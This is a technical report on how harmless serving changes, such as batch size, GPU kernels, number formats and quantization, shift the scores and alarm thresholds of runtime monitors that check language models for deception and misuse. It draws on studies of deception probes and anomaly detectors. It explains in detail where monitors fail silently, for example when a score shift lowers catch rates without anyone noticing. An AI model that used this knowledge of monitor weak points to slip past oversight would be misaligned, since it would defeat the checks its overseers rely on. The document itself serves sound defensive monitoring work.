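# Harmless changes in the serving stack and the runtime monitors of AI models

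## Runtime monitors and the serving stack they depend on

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a language model while people are using it. It reads either the model's text or the numbers the model computes while producing that text, and it raises an alarm when they look deceptive, unsafe or abnormal. The monitor depends on the serving stack, which consists of the hardware, the low-level GPU programs (kernels), the inference engine that schedules requests, the number formats, the tokenizer, the prompt template and the sampling settings that a provider uses to run the model. Engineers often change parts of this stack, usually to save money or time and rarely to change how the model behaves, but these changes can still shift the monitor's scores.

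A provider might handle a million conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless. If its monitor has a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%, it raises an alarm on 1% of harmless conversations, so staff expect about 10,000 alarms a day. Suppose engineers switch to a new inference engine overnight, and by morning alarms are arriving at a rate of 15,000 a day. The increase could come from a change in the model, in the traffic, or only in the engine's arithmetic.

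Nobody can tell from the count. If $p$ is the share of conversations that are harmful, and the monitor catches a share $c$ of those, then

$$\text{alarm rate} = (1-p)\cdot\text{FPR} + p\cdot c$$

With $c$ at 90%, a rise in the alarm rate from 1% to 1.5% fits a rise in $p$ from about zero to 0.56%, or one conversation in 180. An influx of new users with bad intentions or a model that has started to misbehave could account for that. But $p$ may still be zero, with rounding differences in the new engine having pushed the scores of 5,000 harmless conversations above the alarm threshold. Staff who guess wrong will either spend the day on 5,000 false alarms or loosen the monitor in the middle of an attack.

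### How a provider serves a request

The provider's software first wraps the user's message in a prompt template, which adds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and markers that show who is speaking. The tokenizer splits the result into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with an integer. The model receives only this list of integers, so an extra space or a different marker in the template can change its input.

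Computation then runs in two phases, prefill and decode, as *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on emulating serving systems, describes. In prefill, the model reads the prompt. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called the activation, and adds the layer's output to a running sum called the residual stream. Monitors that read activations usually attach there. The engine also stores two vectors per token, a key and a value, in a KV cache so that it need not compute them again. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, reports that prefill needs raw computing power while decode needs fast memory. Some operators therefore run the two phases on separate machines.

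A decode step reads the entire model from memory to produce one token, which wastes most of the GPU's capacity if it serves only one user. The engine therefore processes many requests in a batch, so that they share each read. *GAUSS* (2026), which describes a simulator for serving systems, covers refinements to this method. With continuous batching, the engine can replace a finished request with a waiting one after any token. With chunked prefill, it splits a long prompt into pieces and runs them between other users' decode steps, so that those users' answers don't stall.

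Kernels do the arithmetic for matrix multiplication, normalization, and attention. Operators adopt new kernel libraries such as FlashAttention and FlashInfer because they make each attention operation more efficient, as *Deadline-Aware Adaptive Prefill Chunking for Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) explains. Many kernels add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which changes the rounding.

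The number format determines how coarse the rounding is. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) describes the tradeoff between the two common 16-bit formats. Float16 keeps 10 bits for the digits of a number but cannot represent anything above 65,504. Bfloat16 keeps only 7 bits for the digits but covers the same range as the 32-bit format. Quantization reduces precision further by storing the model's numbers, or computing with them, in 8 or 4 bits.

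At the end of each decode step, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the sampling settings determine how the engine picks one. Greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score, and raising the temperature makes the engine more likely to pick a different one. The chosen token becomes part of the input, so every later activation depends on it.

| Part of the stack | What engineers typically change | Why |
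|---|---|---|
| Prompt template and tokenizer | System prompt wording, speaker markers, tokenizer files | Shorter answers, new features, bug fixes |
| Prefill | Chunk size, reuse of cached prompts | Shorter waits, lower cost |
| Decode | Cache layout, separate machines for decode | Faster output, room for more users |
| Batching | Maximum batch size, scheduler | More output per GPU |
| Kernels and hardware | Library version, GPU generation, number of GPUs per model | Speed, capacity, bug fixes |
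| Number format | 32-bit to 16-bit, quantization to 8 or 4 bits | Less memory, cheaper hardware |
| Sampling | Temperature, length limits, default reasoning effort | Response time, cost, quality |

### Probes, anomaly detectors and text classifiers

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as deception or harmful intent. The simplest kind is linear. In the notation of Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, who developed probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models, a text $S$ of $n$ tokens with activations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ at one layer gets the score

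$$f(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j$$

and the probe raises an alarm when $\sigma(f(S)+b) > \tau$. Training on labelled examples fixes the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The threshold $\tau$ comes last, and somebody has to choose it. Designers can also swap the average for something else, for instance the highest score on any single token, which keeps a short harmful passage from disappearing into a long document.

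Probes are appealing because they add only a few multiplications to the activations the model already computes. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with six orders of magnitude less computation. They suggest using probes as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a more computationally intensive monitor.

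The probe depends on the serving stack for every number it takes as input. Khatri points out that engineers typically train a probe once, under one configuration, and then run it with whatever batch size the scheduler assembles, often at a different precision. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, describes how operators also quantize or fine-tune the model while leaving the probe unchanged.

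Anomaly detectors need no examples of bad behaviour. Their designers collect activations from cases they trust, fit a statistical description of what is normal, and flag whatever lies far from it. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fit a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the trusted cases and score a new case $x$ by its Mahalanobis distance:

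$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance rescaled by how much the trusted data vary in each direction, so a small step in a direction where normal cases vary little counts as a large one. This helps detect threats that nobody has foreseen, which is the method's purpose, but the formula does not distinguish a dangerous departure from a new rounding pattern. Results are uneven even without a serving change. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many combinations of features and scoring rules, and none worked across all their models and tasks.

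Text classifiers read the conversation itself. Often the classifier is another language model with a fixed instruction to look for something, such as help with a cyberattack; the operator appends the conversation and parses the verdict. Duan notes that these text-level guardrails are easier to reuse across models, whereas an activation monitor is tied to the internal geometry of one version of one model. Changes in the served model's arithmetic don't affect how a classifier on a separate system judges a fixed text, but they can affect its verdicts by changing which words the model produces.

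Some text-based monitors also run on the same serving stack as the model they monitor. In October 2026, Anthropic published a method in which Claude writes a short safety assessment of its own conversation right after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags as potentially harmful, at a 1% false positive rate. The assessment takes little extra compute because the conversation is already in the KV cache. For the same reason, a change to the cache, the kernels or the number format affects the monitor as well as the model.

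Operators have good reason to run more than one kind of monitor. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier comparison of probes with text classifiers, found that the two kinds made uncorrelated errors, so each can catch cases that the other misses.

### Ranking cases and raising alarms

Researchers usually summarise a monitor by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. Adding the same amount to every score leaves AUROC unchanged but may double the number of alarms, because alarms at a fixed threshold depend on the absolute scores, especially those of the few harmless cases that score highest.

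A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most deception when few false alarms are allowed. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks such as email and shopping, had a language model judge which of their reports misled the user, and replayed the transcripts through an open model whose activations a probe could read. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979 for outright false claims, but at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 7 of the 37 deceptive runs. Allowing 2% tripled that to 21, and allowing 5% caught all 37, though the sample is small.

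In 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a probe that later studies often use as their baseline. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues described it in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained it on pairs of cases in which the system prompt told the model either to be honest or to deceive, and averaged its scores over the tokens of a response. Its AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 on their test sets. At a threshold where it flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

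The AUROC in this result describes the probe, while the 1% figure also depends on the model, the set of chats and the serving configuration. Apollo's researchers set the threshold $\tau$ on one model under one configuration, and their experiment was not designed to test whether the same $\tau$ would still give 1% with another number format or kernel library.

Some evidence that the threshold is delicate comes from a case with no serving change. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt Apollo's probe at the UK's AI Security Institute and could match the published performance only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The method called for one average score per response and a threshold that 1% of harmless responses would exceed. The code instead pooled the scores of all individual tokens and used their 99th percentile as the threshold. When Cooney and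 colleagues corrected this, the catch rate on a set of role-played deceptions fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction moved only the threshold, so the ranking of responses, and therefore the AUROC, stayed the same. They add that Apollo's researchers had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable, because small changes, such as using a different layer, greatly changed how much the probe caught.

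### What counts as a harmless change

A serving change is harmless if it leaves the model's safety-relevant behaviour unchanged. Given the same requests, the model lies, refuses, assists with harmful projects and hides its actions as often as before, and in the same circumstances. The comparison is between rates because sampling varies the wording from run to run anyway, and a reworded honest answer is still honest. Whether a change is harmless does not depend on the engineers' intentions or on the alarm rate. A steady alarm rate does not prove that a change is harmless, because the change may have disturbed the monitor that raises the alarms.

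Khatri divides numerical disturbances more finely, into three classes. Benign disturbances change the activations but no decision, so they are harmless by definition. Validity failures, in which the number format cannot represent the activations at all, are clearly harmful. Behaviourally consequential disturbances change a discrete choice, such as the next token, and therefore the context for everything generated afterwards. These are the hardest to judge, because a different token may lead to a synonym or to a different course of action, and only comparing behaviour over many requests can show which is typical.

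A change log is not enough to tell which changes are harmless, because the same entry can affect models differently and some changes are never logged. Khatri ran three models in float16. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B worked normally, but Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed the format and became invalid values. Unlogged changes include the shape of the batch, which changes at every step as requests arrive and finish, so users at quiet and busy hours may get different arithmetic even when no engineer has changed the stack.

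Changes also have unintended effects. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three cases from March and April 2026 in Claude Code, the company's programming tool. They concern the quality of answers, not safety, and they arose in the product around the model. The inference layer was unaffected. Engineers made the changes for the usual reasons. They lowered the default reasoning effort to cut waiting times. They added a line to the system prompt to shorten answers, saw no regressions in several weeks of internal testing, and withdrew it when a broader set of evaluations showed a 3% drop. They also set the tool to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn.

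That last change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests and end-to-end tests. The three changes affected different slices of traffic on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline that staff at first found hard to tell from normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the caching fault.

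## How a small numerical change reaches a monitor's score

### Rounding depends on the order of addition

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after most additions, and the total can depend on which numbers they add first. Whole numbers in bfloat16 show this well. Its seven stored binary digits, plus a leading 1 that needs no storing, are enough for every whole number up to 256, but between 256 and 512 neighbouring values lie 2 apart, so 257 doesn't exist. It falls exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties picks 256. Hence

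$$(256+1)+1 = 256+1 = 256, \qquad 256+(1+1) = 256+2 = 258$$

The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the numbers, and NVIDIA's *Accuracy Considerations* warns that in some models the numbers grow from layer to layer.

Real kernels usually add with more precision than this example. According to *Numerical accuracy*, part of the manual for the widely used neural network library PyTorch, matrix multiplications on 16-bit numbers typically keep their running totals in 32 bits. With 32 bits, both orders give 258. Order can still affect the last digits of sums that 32 bits can't hold exactly, and the kernel then rounds the total to 16 bits before passing it on. Two slightly different totals nearly always round to the same bfloat16 value, but occasionally they fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and the results differ by a full bfloat16 step. By default, PyTorch also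 lets kernels do some of the adding for bfloat16 inputs at reduced precision.

A language model computes an enormous number of such sums, many with thousands of terms. Even a short sum can have many possible answers, depending on the order of addition. In its September 2025 post *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers whose exact total is zero in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

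### Why batches, kernels and GPUs change the order

The same input can produce slightly different numbers depending on how many other requests the server processes with it. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab multiplied one row by a matrix on its own, then again alongside 2,047 other rows, and got different answers for that row, although mathematically the other rows should not affect it. Users can't predict how busy the server will be, so the last digits look random to them. A common explanation for this variation is that thousands of GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions. The lab argued that this is mostly wrong, because a model's forward pass rarely uses operations in which the total depends on which core finishes first. When its researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, they got identical bits every time.

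There are exceptions. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran a single request repeatedly on an H100 GPU and got different outputs until they switched off the attention routine from NVIDIA's cuDNN library. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) traces another case to particular kernels that unpack quantized weights. An operator can replace these faulty kernels, whereas the batch effect is a by-product of ordinary optimization.

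*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains the batch effect with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on a GPU with two cores. If the batch holds only one row, the kernel splits the row between the cores to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If the batch holds four rows, there is enough work to give each core whole rows, and the kernel adds each row from left to right. If the kernel keeps its totals in bfloat16, the row 256, 0, 1, 1 sums to 258 when it is alone in the batch but to 256 in a batch of four.

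Production kernels make the same choice on a larger scale. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) print the code of an attention kernel, written by an AI agent, that calculates the number of pieces from the batch size. For long conversations, it cuts each request's cache into nine pieces when eight requests share the batch and leaves it whole when there are 66. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that engines look up kernel settings by the number of tokens in the batch, and choose how several GPUs combine their partial sums by the number of bytes the batch sends. So a kernel with a fixed order of addition does not guarantee stable numbers if the engine switches to another kernel when traffic increases.

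Hardware can change the results for the same reasons. A kernel that splits its work to fill every core will split it differently on a GPU with more cores, and a model spread over four GPUs adds four partial sums instead of the two it would add on two GPUs. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* reports bit-identical results for identical inputs as long as the GPU model, the software stack, the quantization format, the kernel variant and the number of GPUs sharing each layer all stay fixed. If any of these changes, even the text can change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that batch size, GPU count and GPU version can each alter a model's answers significantly, even when the model always picks the highest-scoring token.

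How the engine divides a conversation between prefill and decode also affects the numerical results, and monitors are especially exposed to this. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an attention kernel that works in blocks of 32 tokens. It needs four blocks to process 128 tokens together. If 80 of them are already in the cache and the kernel handles cached and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the remaining 48, so it groups the sums differently. Researchers often train a probe on activations from finished transcripts, which the model processes entirely as prefill. In use, the probe reads activations from decode, so its inputs differ slightly from its training data even if the stack hasn't changed.

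### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

The remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab compiled one kernel configuration and used it for every shape. For attention, it fixed the size of the pieces the cache is cut into, instead of their number. A cache of 1,000 tokens, which an ordinary kernel might cut into four pieces of 250, always becomes three pieces of 256 and one of 232. The company then asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token. It got 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and one with batch-invariant kernels. The answers from the ordinary kernels first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 of the 1,000 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New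 York City".

A kernel that cannot adapt to the batch is slower because it leaves cores idle or does unnecessary work. The two main open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a deterministic mode built on such kernels. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's version. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that this mode slows every request in the batch. When one of eleven simultaneous requests required deterministic output, SGLang slowed down all eleven.

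| Measured by | What they measured | Ordinary kernels | Batch-invariant kernels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Time for 1,000 short answers on one GPU | 26 s | 42 s (55 s before work on the attention kernel) |
| Gond and colleagues | Output of SGLang with 11 requests | 931 tokens/s | 415 tokens/s |
| Zhao and colleagues | One decode step for 32 requests | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |
| Xin and colleagues | Time per output token in vLLM and SGLang, relative to ordinary kernels | 1 | 1.67 to 10.3 |

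The highest ratios come from servers that received requests faster than the deterministic mode could answer them, so the queue kept growing. At loads that mode could handle, the ratios were lower but still high.

Newer methods add much less delay. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant and that the variation comes from the engine switching between them. Their system holds constant the few values that drive the switching, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary engine. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary kernels but process each prompt alone and pad every decode batch to the same size, which cuts the 88.4 milliseconds to 32.6. Qi and colleagues fix the shape of the batch around the requests that need protection, and report a slowdown of less than 1% against standard batching in PyTorch. DeepSeek wrote its own batch-invariant kernels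 for training and serving its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls the overhead in decoding negligible but gives no figure. Few operators could copy that approach, since it required custom kernels for attention and matrix multiplication.

A serving stack that is batch-invariant can lose that property when its operator adopts a new GPU kernel. AI agents now write many GPU kernels, and Bao and colleagues found that 19 of 83 published agent-written kernels gave a request different results depending on its batch. Adding a check for this to the agents' workflow raised the share of kernels that passed from 67.6% to 91.9%, and kept 91.8% of the speed gain the agents had achieved without it.

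For a monitor, the main limitation of batch invariance is how narrow the guarantee is. Zhao and colleagues state that theirs does not extend to other hardware, kernel versions, number formats or numbers of GPUs, and the guarantee of Xin and colleagues also holds only within one deployment. Batch invariance therefore removes differences caused by changes in traffic, but results can still change when engineers upgrade the engine. It does make the effect of an upgrade easier to study, because any remaining difference must come from the upgrade.

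### Rounding noise and quantization error

Nobody has found a preferred direction in rounding noise. Khatri compared activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 and found that all three pairs were about equally far apart, as if each batch size were "an independent draw of rounding noise". If the activations drifted steadily as the batch grew, the distance from 4 to 16 would be the sum of the other two distances. A new configuration produces new noise, which raises some scores and lowers others.

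Quantizing the weights produces a different kind of error. Write $W$ for a layer's weight matrix and $W+E$ for its quantized version. Given an input $x$, the layer used to return $Wx$ and now returns

$$(W+E)x = Wx + Ex$$

Quantizing the model fixes the error matrix $E$. The same input therefore gets the same extra term $Ex$ at any batch size, and running it again won't average the error away. Activations also tend to have a common component, so their average over all traffic, $m$, is not zero. The extra term therefore averages $Em$, a constant push in one direction. If later layers carry part of that push along the direction a probe reads, all the probe's scores shift the same way. The algebra shows only that this shift can happen. Its size depends on the model, the quantization method and the probe.

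Some quantization methods mix the two kinds of error. To store activations in 8 bits, an engine must choose a scale that fits them into the format's range. Xin and colleagues note that some engines set one scale for the whole batch while serving. A very large value in one user's request can then change how the engine rounds the values in other requests in the batch. Separate scales for each token, or scales fixed in advance, avoid this.

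### Why only cases near the threshold flip

For a linear probe, the effect on the score is easy to calculate. Suppose the stack changes a token's activation from $x$ to $x+\delta$. The score changes by

$$\Delta = \left(w^{\top}(x+\delta)+b\right) - \left(w^{\top}x+b\right) = w^{\top}\delta$$

that is, by the probe's weights times the change in the activation. Any part of $\delta$ at right angles to $w$ has no effect at all. If $\delta$ pointed in a random direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, the change would typically be about $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, which for a model with 4,096 dimensions is one sixty-fourth of the worst case. Real noise is not quite so convenient. Khatri found more of it in the directions in which activations naturally vary most, and a probe may well read those.

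If a probe averages over $n$ tokens, its score changes by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w^{\top}\delta_j$. Averaging reduces noise that is independent from token to token by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so a 400-token answer gets a twentieth of the noise of a single token. It doesn't reduce a shift that all tokens share. Probes that take the highest token score don't average out the noise, which also tends to push their scores up slightly because the maximum favors tokens whose scores the noise happened to raise.

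The verdict changes only if the threshold lies between the old score and the new one. Each case has a margin, its distance from the threshold, and a change smaller than the margin cannot flip it. A probe that separates its two classes well has few cases with small margins. For small random changes, the share of cases that flip is approximately

$$\text{flip rate} \approx p(t)\cdot \mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|$$

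where $p(t)$ is the density of scores at the threshold $t$ and $\mathbb{E}\,|\Delta|$ is the average size of the change.

The provider with a million harmless conversations a day and a 1% FPR gets about 10,000 false alarms a day. If the harmless scores follow a Gaussian distribution, random noise with a standard deviation 0.01 times theirs flips about 210 verdicts a day. Roughly half are new alarms and half are alarms that disappear, so the daily total barely changes and nobody notices. Shifting every score up by the same amount adds about 270 alarms and removes none. Neither change matters much at this size, but as the changes grow, a shift becomes a problem far sooner than noise because its effects don't cancel.

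A rounding error can change the model's next token much more easily than it can directly change a probe's verdict. The model picks the highest of perhaps 100,000 scores, and the top two are often nearly tied. In one of the runs by Qi and colleagues, the score of a leading token fell from 24.625 to 24.5 after 280 steps, and another token overtook it. That is the smallest possible change in bfloat16 at this size, since neighbouring values between 16 and 32 lie 0.125 apart. The rest of the answer then came out differently, so any monitor would have had different text to score. A rounding error too small to flip a probe's verdict directly can therefore still flip it by changing the text.

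Monitors that are themselves language models often report a probability, such as the probability of answering "yes, this is harmful". In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how batching changes token probabilities on NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 moved significantly, and those near 0 or 1 moved much less. Most of this difference comes from the formula that converts scores into probabilities. With two possible answers, a small change $\Delta$ in the score changes the probability $p$ by about $p(1-p)\Delta$. For a change of 0.125, that is 0.03 at $p=0.5$ but only 0.001 at $p=0.99$. A threshold of 0.99 is still no safer, because the probabilities of neighbouring cases are also closer together there, so just as many cross the threshold.

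### Two worked examples of threshold damage

The two calculations below use made-up distributions, not measurements. They show how much a change of a given size would matter if it occurred.

Suppose a linear probe's scores on harmless cases follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33. If a serving change raises every score by 0.5 and the threshold stays at 2.33, harmless cases that originally scored above 1.83 will now raise an alarm, and the false positive rate rises to 3.4%.

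| Intended FPR | Threshold | FPR after a shift of +0.5 | FPR after a shift of −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 3.4% | 0.24% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.48% | 0.017% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 0.064% | 0.0012% |

The same shift increases false alarms by a larger factor at stricter thresholds, from 2.5 in the top row to 6.4 in the bottom one. This pattern depends on how quickly a Gaussian tail thins out. If the tail were exponential with the same standard deviation, the shift would multiply false alarms by 1.65 at every threshold. Operators who want to predict the effect on their own monitor therefore need its actual scores on harmless traffic. They need many of them, because only one in 1,000 falls beyond the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%.

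AUROC does not reflect any of this if the scores of harmful cases shift by the same amount. Suppose harmful cases average 3 with the same spread. AUROC is then 0.98 both before and after the shift. At the 1% threshold, the probe catches 75% of harmful cases before the shift, 88% after the upward shift and 57% after a downward one. The downward shift is more dangerous, since staff see fewer alarms and have little reason to complain. If only the harmless scores rose, AUROC would fall only to 0.96.

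Anomaly detectors based on Mahalanobis distance can react far more strongly to noise. When the directions are independent, the square of the distance is a plain sum:

$$d^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

Each term averages 1 on normal data. With $k = 1{,}000$ Gaussian dimensions, $d^2$ averages 1,000, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2k}$, or about 45. Variations in the many terms mostly cancel, so normal cases all have nearly the same distance, and a threshold of 1,107 on $d^2$ gives an FPR of 1%.

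Suppose a serving change adds random noise that raises the variance in every direction by 10%. Every term then grows by 10% on average, so the average of $d^2$ rises to 1,100, just below the threshold, and the FPR jumps from 1% to about 44%. A linear probe reading the same activations measures only one direction, in which the standard deviation grows by about 5% (a factor of $\sqrt{1.1}$). Its FPR rises from 1% to 1.3%.

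The detector does so much worse because it sums a small excess over all 1,000 directions, while the chance variation that could hide the excess largely cancels out. If noise raises every variance by a fraction $\epsilon$, the average of $d^2$ rises by $\epsilon\sqrt{k/2}$ standard deviations, which is 2.2 in this example. With ten directions instead of 1,000, the shift would be 0.22 standard deviations, and the FPR would rise only to 2%.

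To add 10% to every variance, noise would need a standard deviation almost a third as large as the natural one. The rounding noise measured in bfloat16 is typically around 1% of an activation's length. Spread in proportion to the natural variation, noise of 1% would add only 0.01% to each variance and barely change the detector's score. The risk comes from directions where normal activations barely vary, because even small noise can match the natural variation there. If noise equalled the natural variation in 100 of the 1,000 directions and did not affect the other 900, the average of $d^2$ would again rise to 1,100.

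## Experiments that change only batch size, precision or hardware

Khatri's study of September 2026 is the most direct test of whether rounding noise changes a probe's classifications. Khatri ran three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, at batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and in float32, float16 and bfloat16, with the same software and input texts. The inputs were film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, text messages from a spam collection, and questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. For each text, the model generated 20 tokens with greedy decoding. Khatri saved the activations at four depths in the model and at four token positions: the last prompt token and the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens.

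The probes classified reviews as positive or negative, or messages as spam or ordinary. The TruthfulQA questions had no such labels, so Khatri used them only to compare activations. Some probes were linear and others were small neural networks. Khatri trained each one on activations in one number format at batch size 4. One probe for every combination of model, task, format, depth, position and type would have made 864, but Gemma's activations overflowed float16, which left 768. Khatri then tested each probe on every other configuration that its model could run, which made 5,568 tests.

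### Probes that read the prompt

Rounding noise hardly affects probes that read the prompt. Across Khatri's 1,392 tests, accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 reviews in the test set, and in 74% of tests it didn't change at all. When Khatri compared the verdicts case by case, two configurations disagreed on 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300.

In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the two larger models' activations by about 1% of their length. In float16, the same change moved them about an eighth as far, which is expected because float16 has three more bits of precision. On Gemma, the only model that ran in both float32 and bfloat16 on the same GPU, an unlogged change of batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations by 0.49%, slightly more than the 0.44% caused by deliberately switching from float32 to bfloat16.

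In float32, changing the batch size flipped no verdicts in 201,960 evaluations. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the evaluations come from only 1,870 different texts, each counted many times for different models, probe types, positions and pairs of batch sizes. Also, for Llama and Qwen, nearly all the prompt activations were identical to the last bit, so the probes could hardly have disagreed. The evaluations on generated tokens are more informative, because the activations there differed slightly and still no verdict changed.

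### Probes that read generated text

Probes that read generated tokens were much less stable. By the 20th token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two configurations, and accuracy changed by 2.35 points in the worst test. To find out why, Khatri checked whether the two runs had produced the same text. The experiment had not logged the tokens, but they could be recovered from the model's saved scores for every candidate token at the four positions, because greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest score.

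| Position the probe reads | Flips, all texts | Flips where the tokens matched | Flips where the tokens diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Texts whose tokens diverged at any of the four positions made up about a fifth of the cases but about 96% of the flips at the 20th token. Where the tokens matched, the flip rate stayed almost flat. The other 4% or so of the flips may still overstate the effect of arithmetic, because a run could diverge and return to the same token between the positions Khatri checked.

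When the probe read the prompts of the texts that diverge, before the model had written anything, only 0.11% of its verdicts flipped (first row of the table). These texts are therefore unlikely to be simply borderline cases that would flip anyway.

Verdicts seem to become unstable as soon as the text changes, with little further increase as the texts drift apart. Among texts that eventually diverged, the flip rate more than tripled between the 5th and the 20th token, reaching 13%. Most of that increase arose because only a third of these texts had diverged by the 5th token. If almost all the flips at that point came from that third, its flip rate was already about 11%.

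The number format affects how often the text changes, but has little effect on what happens to the verdict afterwards:

| Difference between the two runs | Different token at position 20 | Flips at the prompt | Flips at the 20th token | Flips at the 20th token, diverged texts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, float32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none diverged |
| Batch size, float16 | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% | 15.8% |
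| Batch size, bfloat16 | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% | 13.2% |
| float32 or float16 | 4.7% | 0.012% | 0.72% | 13.3% |
| float32 or bfloat16 | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% | 12.9% |
| bfloat16 or float16 | 29.7% | 0.102% | 4.05% | 12.5% |

The noisier format did not produce more flips among the diverged texts, where it should have produced more too if the arithmetic were disturbing the probe directly.

The measurements also confirm that the model's output tokens change more easily than the probe's verdicts. When Khatri changed the batch size in bfloat16, the first token changed in 2.1% of the texts, while 0.14% of the probe verdicts on the same prompt activations flipped. Probes had less margin later in the text. Where the tokens matched, accuracy fell from 94.6% at the prompt to 87.7% at the 20th generated token, so more cases lay near the decision boundary when the text changed.

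### Flips that accuracy does not show

Most of these flips don't show up in accuracy. With two classes, every flip either corrects an error or creates one, so accuracy changes only by the difference between the two. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts flipped, about nine times the average change in accuracy of 0.31 points. At the prompt, the flip rate was only twice the change in accuracy.

If a flip is equally likely to correct an error or create one, $N$ flips typically change the number of correct verdicts by about $0.8\sqrt{N}$. In a test set of 1,066 reviews, a flip rate of 2.76% means 29 flips, which typically change the number of correct verdicts by about four, or 0.4 points of accuracy. At the prompt there is usually no more than one flip per test set, so little can cancel. The factor of nine therefore depends on the size of the test set. With 100 times as many reviews and the same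 flip rate, accuracy would typically change by only 0.04 points, and the share of verdicts that flipped would be nearly 70 times as large. So although a larger test set gives a better estimate of accuracy, the change in accuracy becomes a worse guide to how stable the individual verdicts are.

Khatri therefore recommends reporting per-example agreement, the share of inputs on which a probe gives the same verdict under two configurations. Measuring agreement requires running the same inputs through both configurations and keeping every verdict, which takes little more work than measuring accuracy twice.

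The verdicts flipped about equally in both directions. At the 20th token, 6,671 moved from the first class to the second and 6,813 moved the other way, a difference that chance easily explains. This is expected if neither configuration is more correct than the other. Both produce activations with the same overall distribution, and a case near the boundary can land on either side in either run. Because the flips nearly cancel out, the total number of alarms barely changes. AUROC accordingly moved by at most 0.05 points, and the share of positive cases caught at a 1% FPR by at most 0.34 points.

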